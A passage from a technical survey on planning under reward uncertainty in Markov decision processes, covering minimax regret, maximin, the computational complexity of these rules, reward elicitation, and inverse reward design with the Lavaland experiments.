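The first line is the regret of policy $\pi$ if $r$ is correct. The second maximizes that regret over reward functions, and the third minimizes this maximum over policies. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, describe the calculation as a game in which the agent commits to a policy, and an imaginary adversary then picks a rival policy and a reward function so that the rival outperforms the agent's policy by as much as possible.

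In the shortcut example, the best possible return is 10 under $r_1$ and 5 under $r_2$, which gives these regrets:

| Policy | Regret under $r_1$ | Regret under $r_2$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| B with probability 5/22, otherwise A | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

A robot that must pick one route takes A, whose largest regret is 5. If it may randomise, it takes B with probability $p$, which gives a regret of $5 - 5p$ under $r_1$ and $17p$ under $r_2$. Raising $p$ lowers the first regret and raises the second, so the largest regret is minimised when the two are equal, at $p = 5/22$.

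If the smallest achievable maximum regret is $\delta$, no policy can beat the minimax-regret policy by more than $\delta$, whichever reward function in the set is correct. For the randomising robot, $\delta$ is about 3.9. Someone who knew the true rewards could earn 10 where the robot expects 6.1, or 5 where it expects 1.1. The bound $\delta$ does not depend on the robot's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so it holds even if they are badly wrong.

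Minimising the largest regret also keeps the choice from depending mainly on reward functions under which every option scores badly. Suppose a third reward function gives −50 for the road and −49 for the ground. A robot using maximin now takes B, accepting the risk of −12 under $r_2$ to improve its worst case from −50 to −49. Under the third reward function, the road has a regret of only 1 and the ground has a regret of 0, so a robot minimising its largest regret behaves as before.

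### Why randomising helps

A and B have their largest regrets under different reward functions. When the robot chooses between them at random, its regret under each reward function is the weighted average of their two regrets, so 17 is averaged with 0 under $r_2$, and 5 with 0 under $r_1$. Mastin, Jaillet and Chin explain this in *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* using an adversary who knows the agent's probabilities but has to choose the rewards before seeing the result of the random draw.

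They studied problems such as selecting a set of items with uncertain costs, and proved that with $k$ possible cost scenarios, randomising can reduce the maximum regret by at most a factor of $k$. For example, suppose a robot must choose one of ten roads, and each road is worth 0 under a different one of ten reward functions and 10 under the other nine. If the robot commits to one road, its maximum regret is 10. If it picks a road uniformly at random, its expected regret is 1 under every reward function, so randomising achieves the full tenfold reduction. When each cost can lie anywhere within its own interval, randomising can at most halve the maximum regret.

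These figures are averages over the coin toss. On a single trip with $r_2$ correct, the mixing robot has a 5 in 22 chance of losing the full 17, while a robot on the road loses nothing. An owner who cares about the largest loss that can actually happen on that trip should prefer A. The average is more relevant to a robot that makes the trip every day and tosses the coin each time, because its average daily loss will settle near 3.9 under either reward function. The robot can do this with a committed policy, since the coin carries no information about the reward.

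Minimax regret also has a counterpart in terms of beliefs. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014), in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*, consider an agent that is unsure which prior to adopt and prepares for the worst one. In the shortcut example, let $q$ be the probability of $r_2$. The expected regret is $5(1-q)$ for A and $17q$ for B, and the agent can secure the smaller of the two. That smaller value is largest at $q = 5/22$, where it is again about 3.9. This is the tipping point at which A and B have the same mean reward. (It equals the probability of taking B because each action has zero regret under one of the two reward functions.)

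So the minimax-regret policy is also a best policy for a mean reward, but the mean is taken under the least favourable belief rather than the agent's own. If the robot's own belief is correct, the mixture has an expected return of 5.14, compared with 5.6 for B. The robot therefore gives up 0.46 in expected return for a guarantee that doesn't rely on its belief.

### Asking the user about the rewards

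A large minimax regret means that more information about the rewards could be valuable, and a value of zero means that the policy is optimal for every reward function that remains possible. The maximin return does not indicate either of these things. Regan and Boutilier used minimax regret to decide which questions to ask a user before the agent commits to a policy.

Each question has the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least $b$?", where $b$ is the midpoint of the range still possible. Either answer cuts the range in half. One can rephrase the question as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, so that the user doesn't have to judge a number. Delage and Mannor had also proposed a way to use money or time to reduce uncertainty, but according to Regan and Boutilier, that method requires a direct, noisy estimate of a reward, which is harder to give than a yes or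 no.

Suppose the robot knows that the road is worth 5 and that crossing the ground is worth something between −12 and 10. Its minimax regret is 3.9, as before. It asks whether crossing is worth at least −1. If the user answers no, the road is certainly best and the regret drops to zero. If the user answers yes, the range becomes −1 to 10 and the regret falls to 2.7. The next question is whether crossing is worth at least 4.5, and a second yes brings the regret down to about 0.5. The robot never needs to learn the exact reward. (Asking whether crossing is worth at least 5 would have settled the matter at once, so the midpoint is a convenient choice but not always the best one.)

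With many states and actions, the agent also has to choose which reward to ask about. Regan and Boutilier compared two methods. One asks about the reward with the widest range. The other, which they call the current-solution method, multiplies the width of each reward's range by how often the agent's policy or the adversary's rival policy takes the corresponding action. It then asks about the reward with the largest product. A wide range on an action that neither policy takes has no effect on the current regret, so a question about it would be wasted.

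They tested both methods on 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, so each MDP had 50 unknown rewards. A program answered the questions using a hidden true reward function. Each method ran once with minimax-regret policies and once with maximin policies. With minimax regret and the current-solution method, the maximum regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per unknown reward. The policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50 questions, and the remaining questions proved it.

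The agent achieved this without learning much about most of the rewards. By the end, the current-solution method had reduced the combined width of the ranges to 67.8% of its original value. Asking about the widest range had reduced it to 15.6%, but regret fell more slowly. With the current-solution method, the agent asked nothing about most state-action pairs and up to eight questions about a few important ones. Except at the very start, this method even produced higher worst-case returns than the maximin procedures, which choose policies to maximise worst-case return, because its questions removed more of the uncertainty that mattered.

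The second test was a computing centre that divides three units of resources between two servers as demand changes. This MDP has 90 states and 10 actions, giving 900 state-action pairs. Each answer takes a lot of computation because a server has to run its own optimisation and simulation to work out what an allocation is worth. Both the maximum regret and the true loss fell almost to zero after 200 questions. On average, the questions covered 106.5 pairs, or about 12%, compared with just over 68% when the same method used maximin policies.

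The computing-centre figures for maximum regret come from a faster approximation that can understate it, so they are a weaker guarantee. The experimenters knew the hidden rewards, so they could also measure the true loss, which confirmed that the policies were good. Real people would be a harder test, because the simulated user never made a mistake and a single wrong answer can permanently remove the correct reward function from the feasible set. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work.

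### Options that nobody takes

Under minimax regret, unlike planning for the mean reward, adding an option that the agent will not choose can change which of the other options it chooses. Suppose the robot discovers a route C through a swamp, worth 25 under $r_1$ and −100 under $r_2$. The best return under $r_1$ rises from 10 to 25, so the largest regret of A, the road, rises from 5 to 20. The largest regret of B is still 17, and that of C is 105. A robot that must pick one route outright now takes B instead of A, although the returns of both are unchanged.

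Randomising does not remove the effect. The best mixture still leaves out C, but the probability of taking B rises from 5/22 to 20/22. The effect comes from taking the maximum, not from using regret. A robot that minimises expected regret under its belief ranks A and B as it did before, because the swamp adds the same amount to the expected regret of each.

Xu's investor example suggests a reply. If people will judge the robot by what it could have earned, a route worth 25 is relevant even if the robot never takes it, because staying on the road now means missing out on 20 instead of 5. The guarantee also has to change, because it compares the robot with every available policy, and the best of these under $r_1$ is now better than before.

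This reply works for an investor whose clients compare funds, but it is less convincing for the robot, whose owner receives 5 from the road whether or not the swamp exists. The list of actions in an MDP is also partly the modeller's choice, so two engineers who agree about every reward on the road and the unfamiliar ground could send the robot different ways because only one of them included the swamp in the model.

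## What it costs to compute a single policy, 2009 to 2026

The shortcut example has only two actions, so one can find the best policy under each rule by hand. An MDP with 10 states and 5 actions has almost ten million deterministic policies, which take one fixed action in each state. With 20 states there are about 95 trillion. Nobody can try them all, so a rule is useful for larger problems only if there is a quicker way to find its best policy.

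A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so many instances of an NP-hard problem may still be easy.

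### Rules that lead to linear programs

Planning for the mean reward costs one ordinary MDP. The linear program over occupancy measures has one variable for each pair of state and action. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, also give the equivalent program with one unknown value $V(s)$ for each state. For the mean reward it is

$$\min_V \sum_s p_0(s)V(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(s) \ge \bar r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)V(s') \ \text{ for all } s,a.$$

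Policies may randomise, but they don't need to, because some deterministic policy is always optimal.

Maximin over a finite list of reward functions is also a linear program. The agent maximises a number $y$ subject to $u^\top r_i \ge y$ for every reward function $r_i$ on the list, where $u$ is an occupancy measure. If the reward function can be anywhere in a polytope, a bounded region described by linear inequalities $Cr \le d$, there are infinitely many such constraints. Linear programming duality removes them by replacing the minimum over $r$ with a maximum over a new vector $z$:

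$$\max_{u,\,z}\ -d^\top z \quad \text{subject to} \quad C^\top z = -u,\quad z \ge 0,\quad u \text{ an occupancy measure}.$$

If each reward has a separate range, the calculation is simpler still. The entries of $u$ are never negative, so the worst case puts every reward at its lower bound, and the agent only has to solve one ordinary MDP with those rewards.

To minimise maximum regret over a finite list of reward functions, the agent first solves one ordinary MDP per reward function to find the best returns $\rho^*(r_i)$. It then minimises $\delta$ subject to $\rho^*(r_i) - u^\top r_i \le \delta$ for every $i$. In the shortcut example the constraints are $5 - 5p \le \delta$ and $17p \le \delta$, so $\delta$ is smallest at $p = 5/22$, as before.

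The programs for maximin and minimax regret rely on randomisation. If the policy must be deterministic, both rules are NP-hard even with two reward functions and known transitions. The proof uses the partition problem, which is NP-hard and asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. It constructs a decision problem with one state per number, visited in order. In each state, one action gives a reward equal to that number under the first reward function and nothing under the second, and the other action does the reverse. Rewards are scaled up in later states to cancel the discounting. A deterministic policy therefore splits the numbers into two groups, and its worst-case return is half the total only if the groups have equal sums. A randomised policy can choose each action with equal probability in every state and expect half the total under either reward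 function. The same argument works for regret because the best possible return is the full total under each function.

### Minimax regret over a range of rewards

Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that computing minimax regret is NP-hard when the reward function can be anywhere in a polytope. Their result assumes that only the rewards vary, and it allows randomised policies. The difficulty comes from regret being convex in $r$. Regan and Boutilier point out in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011) that the best achievable return $\rho^*(r)$ is convex because it is the maximum of many linear functions of $r$, one for each policy. Subtracting the chosen policy's return, which is linear in $r$, keeps the function convex.

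A convex function reaches its maximum over a polytope at a corner, but it can have local maxima at many corners. Suppose the road is worth 5, the unfamiliar ground is worth $x$, somewhere between −12 and 10, and the robot picks each route half the time. Its regret is 8.5 at $x=-12$, falls to 0 at $x=5$ and rises again to 2.5 at $x=10$. A search that starts at $x=7$ and only moves toward higher regret stops at $x=10$ and misses the maximum at $x=-12$.

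Each unknown reward has a range with two ends, so 50 rewards that vary independently give $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, corners. Listing them all is impractical, and Xu and Mannor's proof makes it very unlikely that any method is fast in every case. But if the polytope is given as a short list of its corners, the largest regret must occur at one of them, and the linear program for a finite list is enough.

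Regan and Boutilier's 2009 method adds reward functions to a linear program one at a time. It solves the program for a few reward functions, finds the reward function and rival policy that give the resulting policy its largest regret, adds that pair and repeats. In the example, it might begin with $x=10$ alone and choose the ground. That policy's largest regret is 17, at $x=-12$, so the method adds that value. With both values in the program, the robot takes the ground with probability 5/22. No other value of $x$ gives a regret above 3.9, so the method stops.

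The linear program is quick to solve in each round, but the search for the largest regret uses a yes-or-no variable for every state and action. On random MDPs, the search's running time grew faster than the number of states, and exact answers were feasible only for small problems. Letting the variables take fractional values made the search much faster, with an average error in minimax regret of well under 10%. With fractional values, each calculation for the computing centre with 90 states took under three seconds. Maximin needed much less computation on the same kinds of problems.

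Dynamic programming, which plans backwards one step at a time, is the usual way to speed up such calculations. Regan and Boutilier rejected it here because it would let the imaginary adversary choose a different reward function at each step, even though the true one is fixed.

### The percentile criterion

*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* describes percentile optimisation as NP-hard and credits the result to Delage and Mannor. A finite list shows where the difficulty arises. Suppose 100 reward functions are equally likely and the agent wants a return that it can count on with 90% probability. It may ignore any ten of them and use maximin on the other 90. Each choice of ten leads to an easy linear program, but there are about 17 trillion choices. (Conditional value at risk, which averages the worst returns, avoids this choice and leads to a single linear program.)

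When policies may randomise and only the rewards are uncertain, a normal belief over rewards makes the problem tractable at confidence levels of 50% or more. The agent maximises the mean return minus $z_{1-\varepsilon}$ standard deviations, where $z_{1-\varepsilon}$ depends on the confidence level. The standard deviation, $\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma u}$, is convex in $u$, and $z_{1-\varepsilon}$ is not negative at these levels, so the objective is concave and any local maximum is global. The constraints on $u$ are linear, so this is a second-order cone program, which standard software solves efficiently. Below 50% confidence, $z_{1-\varepsilon}$ is negative and the objective becomes convex, so the agent faces the same problem of many local maxima as with regret.

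### Algorithms built on nondominated policies

A policy is nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward function in the set. The rival policy in the regret calculation is always nondominated, because the adversary picks the best policy for some reward function. An agent with a complete list of nondominated policies can therefore find its largest regret by solving one small linear program for each policy on the list. It no longer needs yes-or-no variables, but it has to build the list first.

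In 2010, Regan and Boutilier gave an algorithm that builds a list of policies, each optimal for some possible reward function. For each policy already on the list, it tries changing the action in one state and searches for a reward function under which the changed policy would beat every policy on the list. If there is one, the algorithm solves the MDP for that reward function and adds the optimal policy. Each search is a linear program with a constraint for every policy found so far, so the searches become slower as the list grows.

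Oh and Kim removed this dependence with a geometric method. The set of reward functions divides into regions, each with its own optimal policy, and linear inequalities describe the borders. The algorithm starts in one region, steps across each border, solves the MDP on the other side and continues until it has visited every region. It finds a region's borders without comparing that region's policy with the rest of the list, so its running time grows only linearly with the number of nondominated policies. On random problems it was orders of magnitude faster than the 2010 algorithm.

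The number of nondominated policies limits both algorithms. It can be as high as the number of deterministic policies, but it was far lower in Oh and Kim's tests, partly because the reward function depended on only two to four unknown numbers. Tests with 64 states and 5 actions averaged about 1,250 nondominated policies when there were three unknown numbers and about 10,700 when there were four.

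An incomplete list of policies is often good enough. For the problems with four unknown numbers, an approximate version of the geometric method came within 1% of the true minimax regret in 32.5 seconds, using about 840 policies. The approximate version of the 2010 algorithm did not get that close within 20 minutes. It took 243 seconds to get within 5%, while the geometric method took 26, although the 2010 algorithm needed only a tenth as many policies.

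Regan and Boutilier's 2011 algorithm also bounds the error from using an incomplete list of policies. It checks the corners of the current regions, finds where the best listed policy falls furthest short of the true optimum, and adds the optimal policy for that point. If the largest shortfall is $\varepsilon$, the chosen policy's maximum regret is at most $2\varepsilon$ above the minimum possible. On random problems, a list of 500 policies reduced the shortfall to under 1% of its starting value.

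One test of this method used a model of a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. The reward function had 12 unknown parameters, and a simulated caregiver answered questions to narrow them down. The list held fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies so that each calculation would take less than a second. With a fixed list, the bound on regret stalled at about 18% of its initial value after 40 questions. When the algorithm used ten seconds between questions to drop policies that the answers had ruled out and add better ones, it found an optimal policy after about 60 questions.

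### When the transitions also differ

If the transitions differ between hypotheses, averaging the rewards no longer reduces the problem to an ordinary MDP. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (William Brown, 2022) proves that deciding whether any single policy reaches a given average return over a list of MDPs is NP-complete when episodes last three or more steps. (NP-complete means NP-hard, with solutions that are quick to check.) It also proves that guaranteeing any fixed fraction greater than 7/8 of the best average is NP-hard.

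The proof uses 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. A clause is a condition such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". The construction has one state for each variable, with the actions "true" and "false", and turns each clause into an MDP. The agent starts at the clause's first variable. If its action makes that part of the clause true, it earns 1 and the episode is effectively over. Otherwise it moves to the clause's next variable, and it earns nothing if all three actions fail.

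A policy that depends only on the state must give $x_2$ the same value in every MDP, so it amounts to one setting of the variables, and its average return is the share of clauses that hold. Some policy averages 1 exactly when all the clauses can hold together. Setting each variable by a coin toss makes 7/8 of the clauses hold on average, because a clause fails only when all three of its parts fail. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard. No known efficient planner can therefore guarantee much more in these MDPs than random action achieves.

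Brown's theorem also covers policies that depend on the time step, which could set $x_2$ to true at step 1 and false at step 2. The proof includes every clause in all six orders to deal with this, but that isn't enough. A counterexample has five variables and, for every three of them, one clause that requires at least one to be true and another that requires at least one to be false. These clauses cannot all hold, since at least three of the five variables must have the same value. But a policy that sets every variable to true at step 1 and false at step 2 earns 1 in every MDP.

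Two changes repair the proof. Adding MDPs that give reward only if the policy assigns a variable the same value at different steps restores NP-completeness for three-step episodes. Having every MDP go through all the variables in the same order can keep the 7/8 limit, because each variable then always comes up at the same step, but the episodes have to be as long as the list of variables.

Only the transitions differ in this construction, so the hardness does not come from uncertain rewards. Randomising doesn't help, because the average return is linear in the action probabilities at any one state and time step when the rest of the policy is fixed. The agent can therefore always switch to the best action there without lowering its average return.

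In practice, planners settle for good policies without a guarantee that they are optimal. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (Su and Petrik, 2024) presents a method that improves a policy one time step at a time. The method treats reaching a state as evidence about which model is correct, since some models lead there more often than others. A planner can calculate this evidence in advance, so the policy is still fixed before it is used. The average return never falls from one round to the next, but the method can stop too early when the only way to improve the policy is to change its actions in two states at once.

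On a pest-control problem with 100 models, their method achieved an average return of −1,067, compared with −2,147 for a policy computed from averaged rewards and transitions. Planning with the correct model each time would have averaged −882. Their method took 5.4 minutes, while averaging took 0.4 minutes. On inventory and HIV-treatment problems, the two methods did equally well.

Song and Marrero (2026) proved in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* that deciding whether even one deterministic policy's regret exceeds a limit is NP-hard when each transition probability lies in a range, even if the rewards are known. They also found a three-state example in which the regret reaches about 1.63 inside the set of possible transitions but only 1.43 at its corners. But when the rewards are uncertain and the transitions are known, the largest regret is always at a corner of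 the set of possible rewards.

### Preparing a small set of policies

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, studied an agent that prepares $k$ policies in advance, learns which MDP is correct just before it starts and then uses the most suitable policy. Their example is a rescue team that can train for only a few plans but will learn which routes are blocked when it arrives. The MDPs on the list may differ in their rewards, transitions and starting states. The policies must be deterministic and depend only on the current state. The aim is to find

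$$\min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k}\ \max_{M}\ \min_{i}\ \big[\rho^*_M - \rho_M(\pi_i)\big],$$

where $\rho_M(\pi_i)$ is the return of policy $\pi_i$ in MDP $M$ and $\rho^*_M$ is the best return possible there. In the shortcut example, the best single deterministic policy has a maximum regret of 5. Two policies reduce it to zero, because the robot learns which reward function is correct before it has to choose a route.

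Lutz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard even for $k=1$. Their proof also turns each clause of a 3-SAT problem into an MDP, but all the MDPs go through the variables in the same order and differ only in their transitions. A policy has zero regret in all of them exactly when its setting of the variables satisfies every clause. The proof as written does not account for discounting, which makes a clause worth less if a later variable satisfies it. Setting the reward for success at the $i$-th variable to $\gamma^{-(i-1)}$ instead of 1 corrects this. Allowing random policies would not make the problem easy, because zero regret requires certain success in every MDP, so every setting that a random policy might produce would have to satisfy all the clauses.

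The KAPS algorithm finds an exact answer with two nested searches. The outer search divides the MDPs into $k$ groups that will each share a policy, and the inner search finds the best policy for each group. The inner search repeatedly picks a state and an action, then splits the remaining policies into those that take that action there and those that don't. For each part, it solves every MDP in the group separately under the restrictions so far. The largest regret among these solutions is a lower bound for that part, since requiring the MDPs to share one policy can't reduce it. If the bound is at least as high as the largest regret of the best policy found so far, the algorithm discards that part. It finds good candidates early by planning for the average of the group's MDPs.

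Adding an MDP to a group can never reduce the group's regret, so the outer search can reject bad groupings early by first assigning the MDPs that conflict most with others.

Lutz and colleagues tested KAPS on 13 versions of six problems, including disaster rescue, machine maintenance and a simulated taxi. With $k=1$ and a five-minute limit, it found the lowest regret of any method on 11 of the 13. On the other two, an existing exact method based on mixed-integer programming had a regret 0.01 lower. KAPS proved that its answer was optimal in nine cases, while the older exact method did so in three. On the taxi problem, which has 501 states and six possible MDPs, KAPS found a policy with a maximum regret of 12.5, compared with 21.3 for the next best methods. An approximate method from *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020), which writes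 regret as a sum of expected losses at each step, reached 38.9.

Increasing $k$ from one to two gave the largest drop in regret on every problem. Two policies eliminated regret on the power-management and frozen-lake problems. On the others, adding more policies reduced regret further, but by less. With $k=2$, KAPS solved maintenance problems with up to 501 states, and others with up to 100 possible MDPs, within about 100 seconds each. NP-hardness therefore doesn't rule out exact answers for structured problems of moderate size.

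The results for two or more policies require the agent to learn the correct model before acting. If it never learns the model, it cannot tell which of its prepared policies to use, so only the results for $k=1$ apply.

### The cost of an adaptive policy

An adaptive agent faces a partially observed MDP, where the hidden part of the state is which model is correct. The best action can depend on everything the agent has seen so far, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with episode length.

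Finite-horizon planning in partially observed MDPs is PSPACE-complete, a result that Brown credits to Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987). PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It includes every NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that its hardest problems are harder than those. The result covers partially observed MDPs in general, so planning is no harder when the hidden model never changes, but the result doesn't by itself prove that this special case is equally hard.

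In Su and Petrik's experiments, the committed policy for a problem about swimming up a river took 0.29 minutes to compute and earned 204. Two standard approximate methods for partially observed MDPs, which produce adaptive policies, took 68 and 712 minutes and earned 58 and 190. Neither finished within 900 minutes on three of the other four problems. An exact adaptive policy would earn at least as much as the committed one, so the lower returns come from poor approximations. Another adaptive method, which samples a model from the belief and needs less computation, earned slightly more than the committed policy on the inventory problem (327 against 323) and less on the others.

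The table lists the costs by rule. "Both" means that rewards and transitions may differ between hypotheses.

| Problem | What varies | May policies randomise? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | Rewards | Yes, but no need | One ordinary MDP, polynomial time |
| Maximin, finite list or polytope | Rewards | Yes | Linear program |
| Minimax regret, finite list | Rewards | Yes | One MDP per reward function, then a linear program |
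| Maximin or minimax regret, two reward functions | Rewards | No | NP-hard |
| Minimax regret, polytope given by inequalities | Rewards | Yes | NP-hard |
| Percentile criterion, general belief | Rewards | Yes | NP-hard |
| Percentile criterion, normal belief, confidence of at least 50% | Rewards | Yes | Second-order cone program |
| Best average return over a list of MDPs | Transitions are enough | Yes, but no gain if the policy may depend on the time step | NP-complete from three steps |
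| Checking one policy's largest regret | Transitions, within ranges | No, one fixed deterministic policy | NP-hard |
| Minimax regret over a list of MDPs, $k$ prepared policies | Both, though transitions are enough for hardness | No | NP-hard even for $k=1$ |
| Best adaptive policy | Both | Yes, but no need | Partially observed MDP; PSPACE-complete in general over a finite horizon |

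## Cautious planning when the stated objective may be wrong, 2017 to 2021

The rules so far start from a list of possible reward functions. In practice, a designer usually writes a single reward function, tests it in a few environments and then uses the robot elsewhere. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, a way to turn that single reward function into a belief about which one the designer intended, and combined it with cautious planning.

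In one example, a designer expects a robot to encounter only dirt paths and grass, and writes a reward function for reaching a target quickly while staying off the grass. The robot is then used in a place that also has lava. Because the reward function doesn't account for lava, a robot that follows it literally may drive straight through the lava.

### The stated reward function as evidence

The method describes each trajectory by a vector of features $\phi$, such as the number of steps on grass, and gives each feature a weight. The trajectory's reward is $w^\top\phi$. The designer wants the weights $w$ but writes down $\tilde w$, perhaps by mistake. The main assumption is that designers tend to write weights that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

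$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big).$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ contains the average features of a robot that follows $\tilde w$ in the training environment, and $\beta$ sets how good the designer is at choosing weights. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w),$$

where $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the weights that the designer might have written. Without $Z(w)$, weights that made every trajectory look good would seem more likely than they are.

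The training environment has no lava, so the lava count in $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever reward function the designer writes. The weight on lava therefore drops out of both the numerator and $Z(w)$. If the lava weight is independent of the other weights in the prior, the robot's belief about it doesn't change, even if the designer gave lava a weight of zero.

Features that always occur together have a similar effect. Suppose two sensors both recognise the target correctly in training, and the designer puts all the weight on the first. Splitting the weight between the sensors would have produced the same behaviour, so the robot cannot tell which one the designer meant to rely on.

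Computing $Z(w)$ exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every possible $\tilde w$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of possible weights. The other replaces the stated reward function with $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in training, then applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

### Two worst-case planners

If the prior for lava's weight is centred on zero, its mean stays at zero, and a robot that plans for the mean reward treats lava as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted the robot to avoid trajectories whose value was very uncertain, so they drew a set of weights $w_i$ from the belief and planned for the worst of them. They compared two planners:

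$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{one minimum per trajectory:} &\quad \max_{\xi}\ \min_i\ w_i^\top \phi(\xi), \\
\text{one minimum per time step:} &\quad \max_{\xi}\ \sum_{t} \min_i\ w_i^\top \phi(s_t),
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\xi$ is a trajectory and $s_t$ is its state at time $t$. The first planner uses maximin over the sampled reward functions. The second takes the lowest reward that any sample gives to each state and then solves an ordinary MDP.

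The second planner is more pessimistic because the worst case can change from one step to the next. Suppose a path crosses lava and then ice. One sample gives −10 for lava and 10 for ice, and another reverses these values. The path is worth 0 under both samples, but the second planner values it at −20. Regan and Boutilier had rejected planning of this kind for minimax regret because the true reward function does not change from step to step.

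Even so, the second planner was much better at avoiding dangerous terrain in a preliminary test. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspected that this was because they had only a limited number of samples. Taking one minimum per trajectory requires a single sample that gives low rewards to every dangerous terrain, whereas taking one per time step lets the planner use different samples for different dangers.

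The difference can be large. Suppose five unfamiliar terrains are each bad in half of all samples, independently of the others. With five samples, the chance that every terrain is bad in at least one sample is $(31/32)^5$, or about 85%. The chance that at least one sample has all five bad is only about 15%. The second planner's extra pessimism therefore partly makes up for a poor approximation of the belief.

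### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on small grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, apart from the targets. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured the share of test runs in which a robot using their method entered lava, and compared it with the share for a robot that took the stated reward function literally.

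In the first of four conditions, the robot could recognise each terrain, including lava, but the training maps gave no information about lava's value. In the second, it had two sensors that agreed in training, but on the test maps one misclassified lava as the target and the other misclassified it as grass.

The last two conditions were harder because the robot had no feature for lava. Instead, each terrain produced its own pattern of 50 noisy measurements. The designer intended rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the third condition, a linear model fitted to 1,000 examples of these terrains predicted the reward directly from the measurements. In the fourth, a classifier labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on that label.

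The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one, and it did about as well with raw measurements as when it could recognise each terrain. Every method had much more difficulty when the robot relied on a classifier. The classifier often labelled at least one lava square as the target, and the robot had to infer its uncertainty from labels that lacked much of the original information.

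These results support combining inverse reward design with cautious planning, but they don't show how much each contributed. A comparison with a robot that planned for the mean of the same belief would have helped to show this. The measure also ignores whether the robot reached the target, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. Lava was always bad, so the experiments could not show how much reward a cautious robot misses when something unfamiliar is good.

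### Adding a constant can change the worst case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that worst-case planning depends on where each reward function puts its zero. Adding the same amount to every policy's return under one reward function can change which reward function is the worst case. It does not change the mean-reward policy, because the ranking of policies by expected return stays the same. Multiplying one reward function by a constant, however, can change the mean-reward policy.

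If both payoffs under $r_1$ in the shortcut example fall by 20, a robot using maximin now takes B, as the second row of the table shows. The other rows set one route's payoff to zero under both reward functions.

| Change to the payoffs | A under $r_1$, $r_2$ | B under $r_1$, $r_2$ | Worst case for A | Worst case for B | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 5 | 10, −12 | 5 | −12 | A |
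| Subtract 20 under $r_1$ | −15, 5 | −10, −12 | −15 | −12 | B |
| Set A to zero | 0, 0 | 5, −17 | 0 | −17 | A |
| Set B to zero | −5, 17 | 0, 0 | −5 | 0 | B |

B's mean reward is 0.6 higher than A's in every row, but under maximin the robot chooses whichever route has been set to zero. If the robot may randomise, its choice still changes in the second row, where it takes B with probability 10/11. Minimax regret is unaffected by which route is set to zero, because the constant cancels when one return is subtracted from another.

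If the payoffs are sums of money, zero has a meaning and the worst case is well defined. But a belief inferred from behaviour usually can't determine the zero, because adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change what anyone does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that shifting all the features in the training environment by a constant doesn't change the belief their method infers. They therefore had to choose a reference point, and tried three.

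The first reference point Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used was the robot's initial state, which they gave a reward of zero under every reward function. A very uncertain robot then tries to stay where it is. The second was the average features from training, so an uncertain robot tries to behave as it would have done there. This second reference point worked best in the preliminary test, probably because the test maps usually had a route similar to those in training. The researchers expected the best reference point to depend on the situation.

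The third reference point was $\log \int \exp(w_i^\top\phi(\xi))\,d\xi$, which measures how much reward is available across all trajectories. In the shortcut example it is $\log(e^5 + e^{10}) \approx 10.01$ under $r_1$ and almost exactly 5 under $r_2$. Both values are very close to the best returns, so subtracting them gives worst cases of about −5 for A and −17 for B, which are the largest regrets calculated earlier with the sign reversed. Worst-case planning with this reference point is therefore a smoothed version of minimax regret.

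### Averaging over the worst part of the belief

The worst case over a set of samples also depends on the size of the set, since a larger set is more likely to include an extreme reward function. Brown and colleagues instead used conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst $1-\alpha$ fraction of the belief, for a chosen confidence level $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$ it is the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it approaches the worst case.

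Unlike the percentile criterion, CVaR takes account of how bad the worst outcomes are, and it is much easier to optimise.

In the shortcut example, let $q = 1-\alpha$ be the fraction of the belief that the robot averages over. A is always worth 5. When $q$ is at most 0.2, the worst fraction lies entirely within $r_2$, so B is worth −12. When $q$ is larger, the average includes all of $r_2$ and some of $r_1$:

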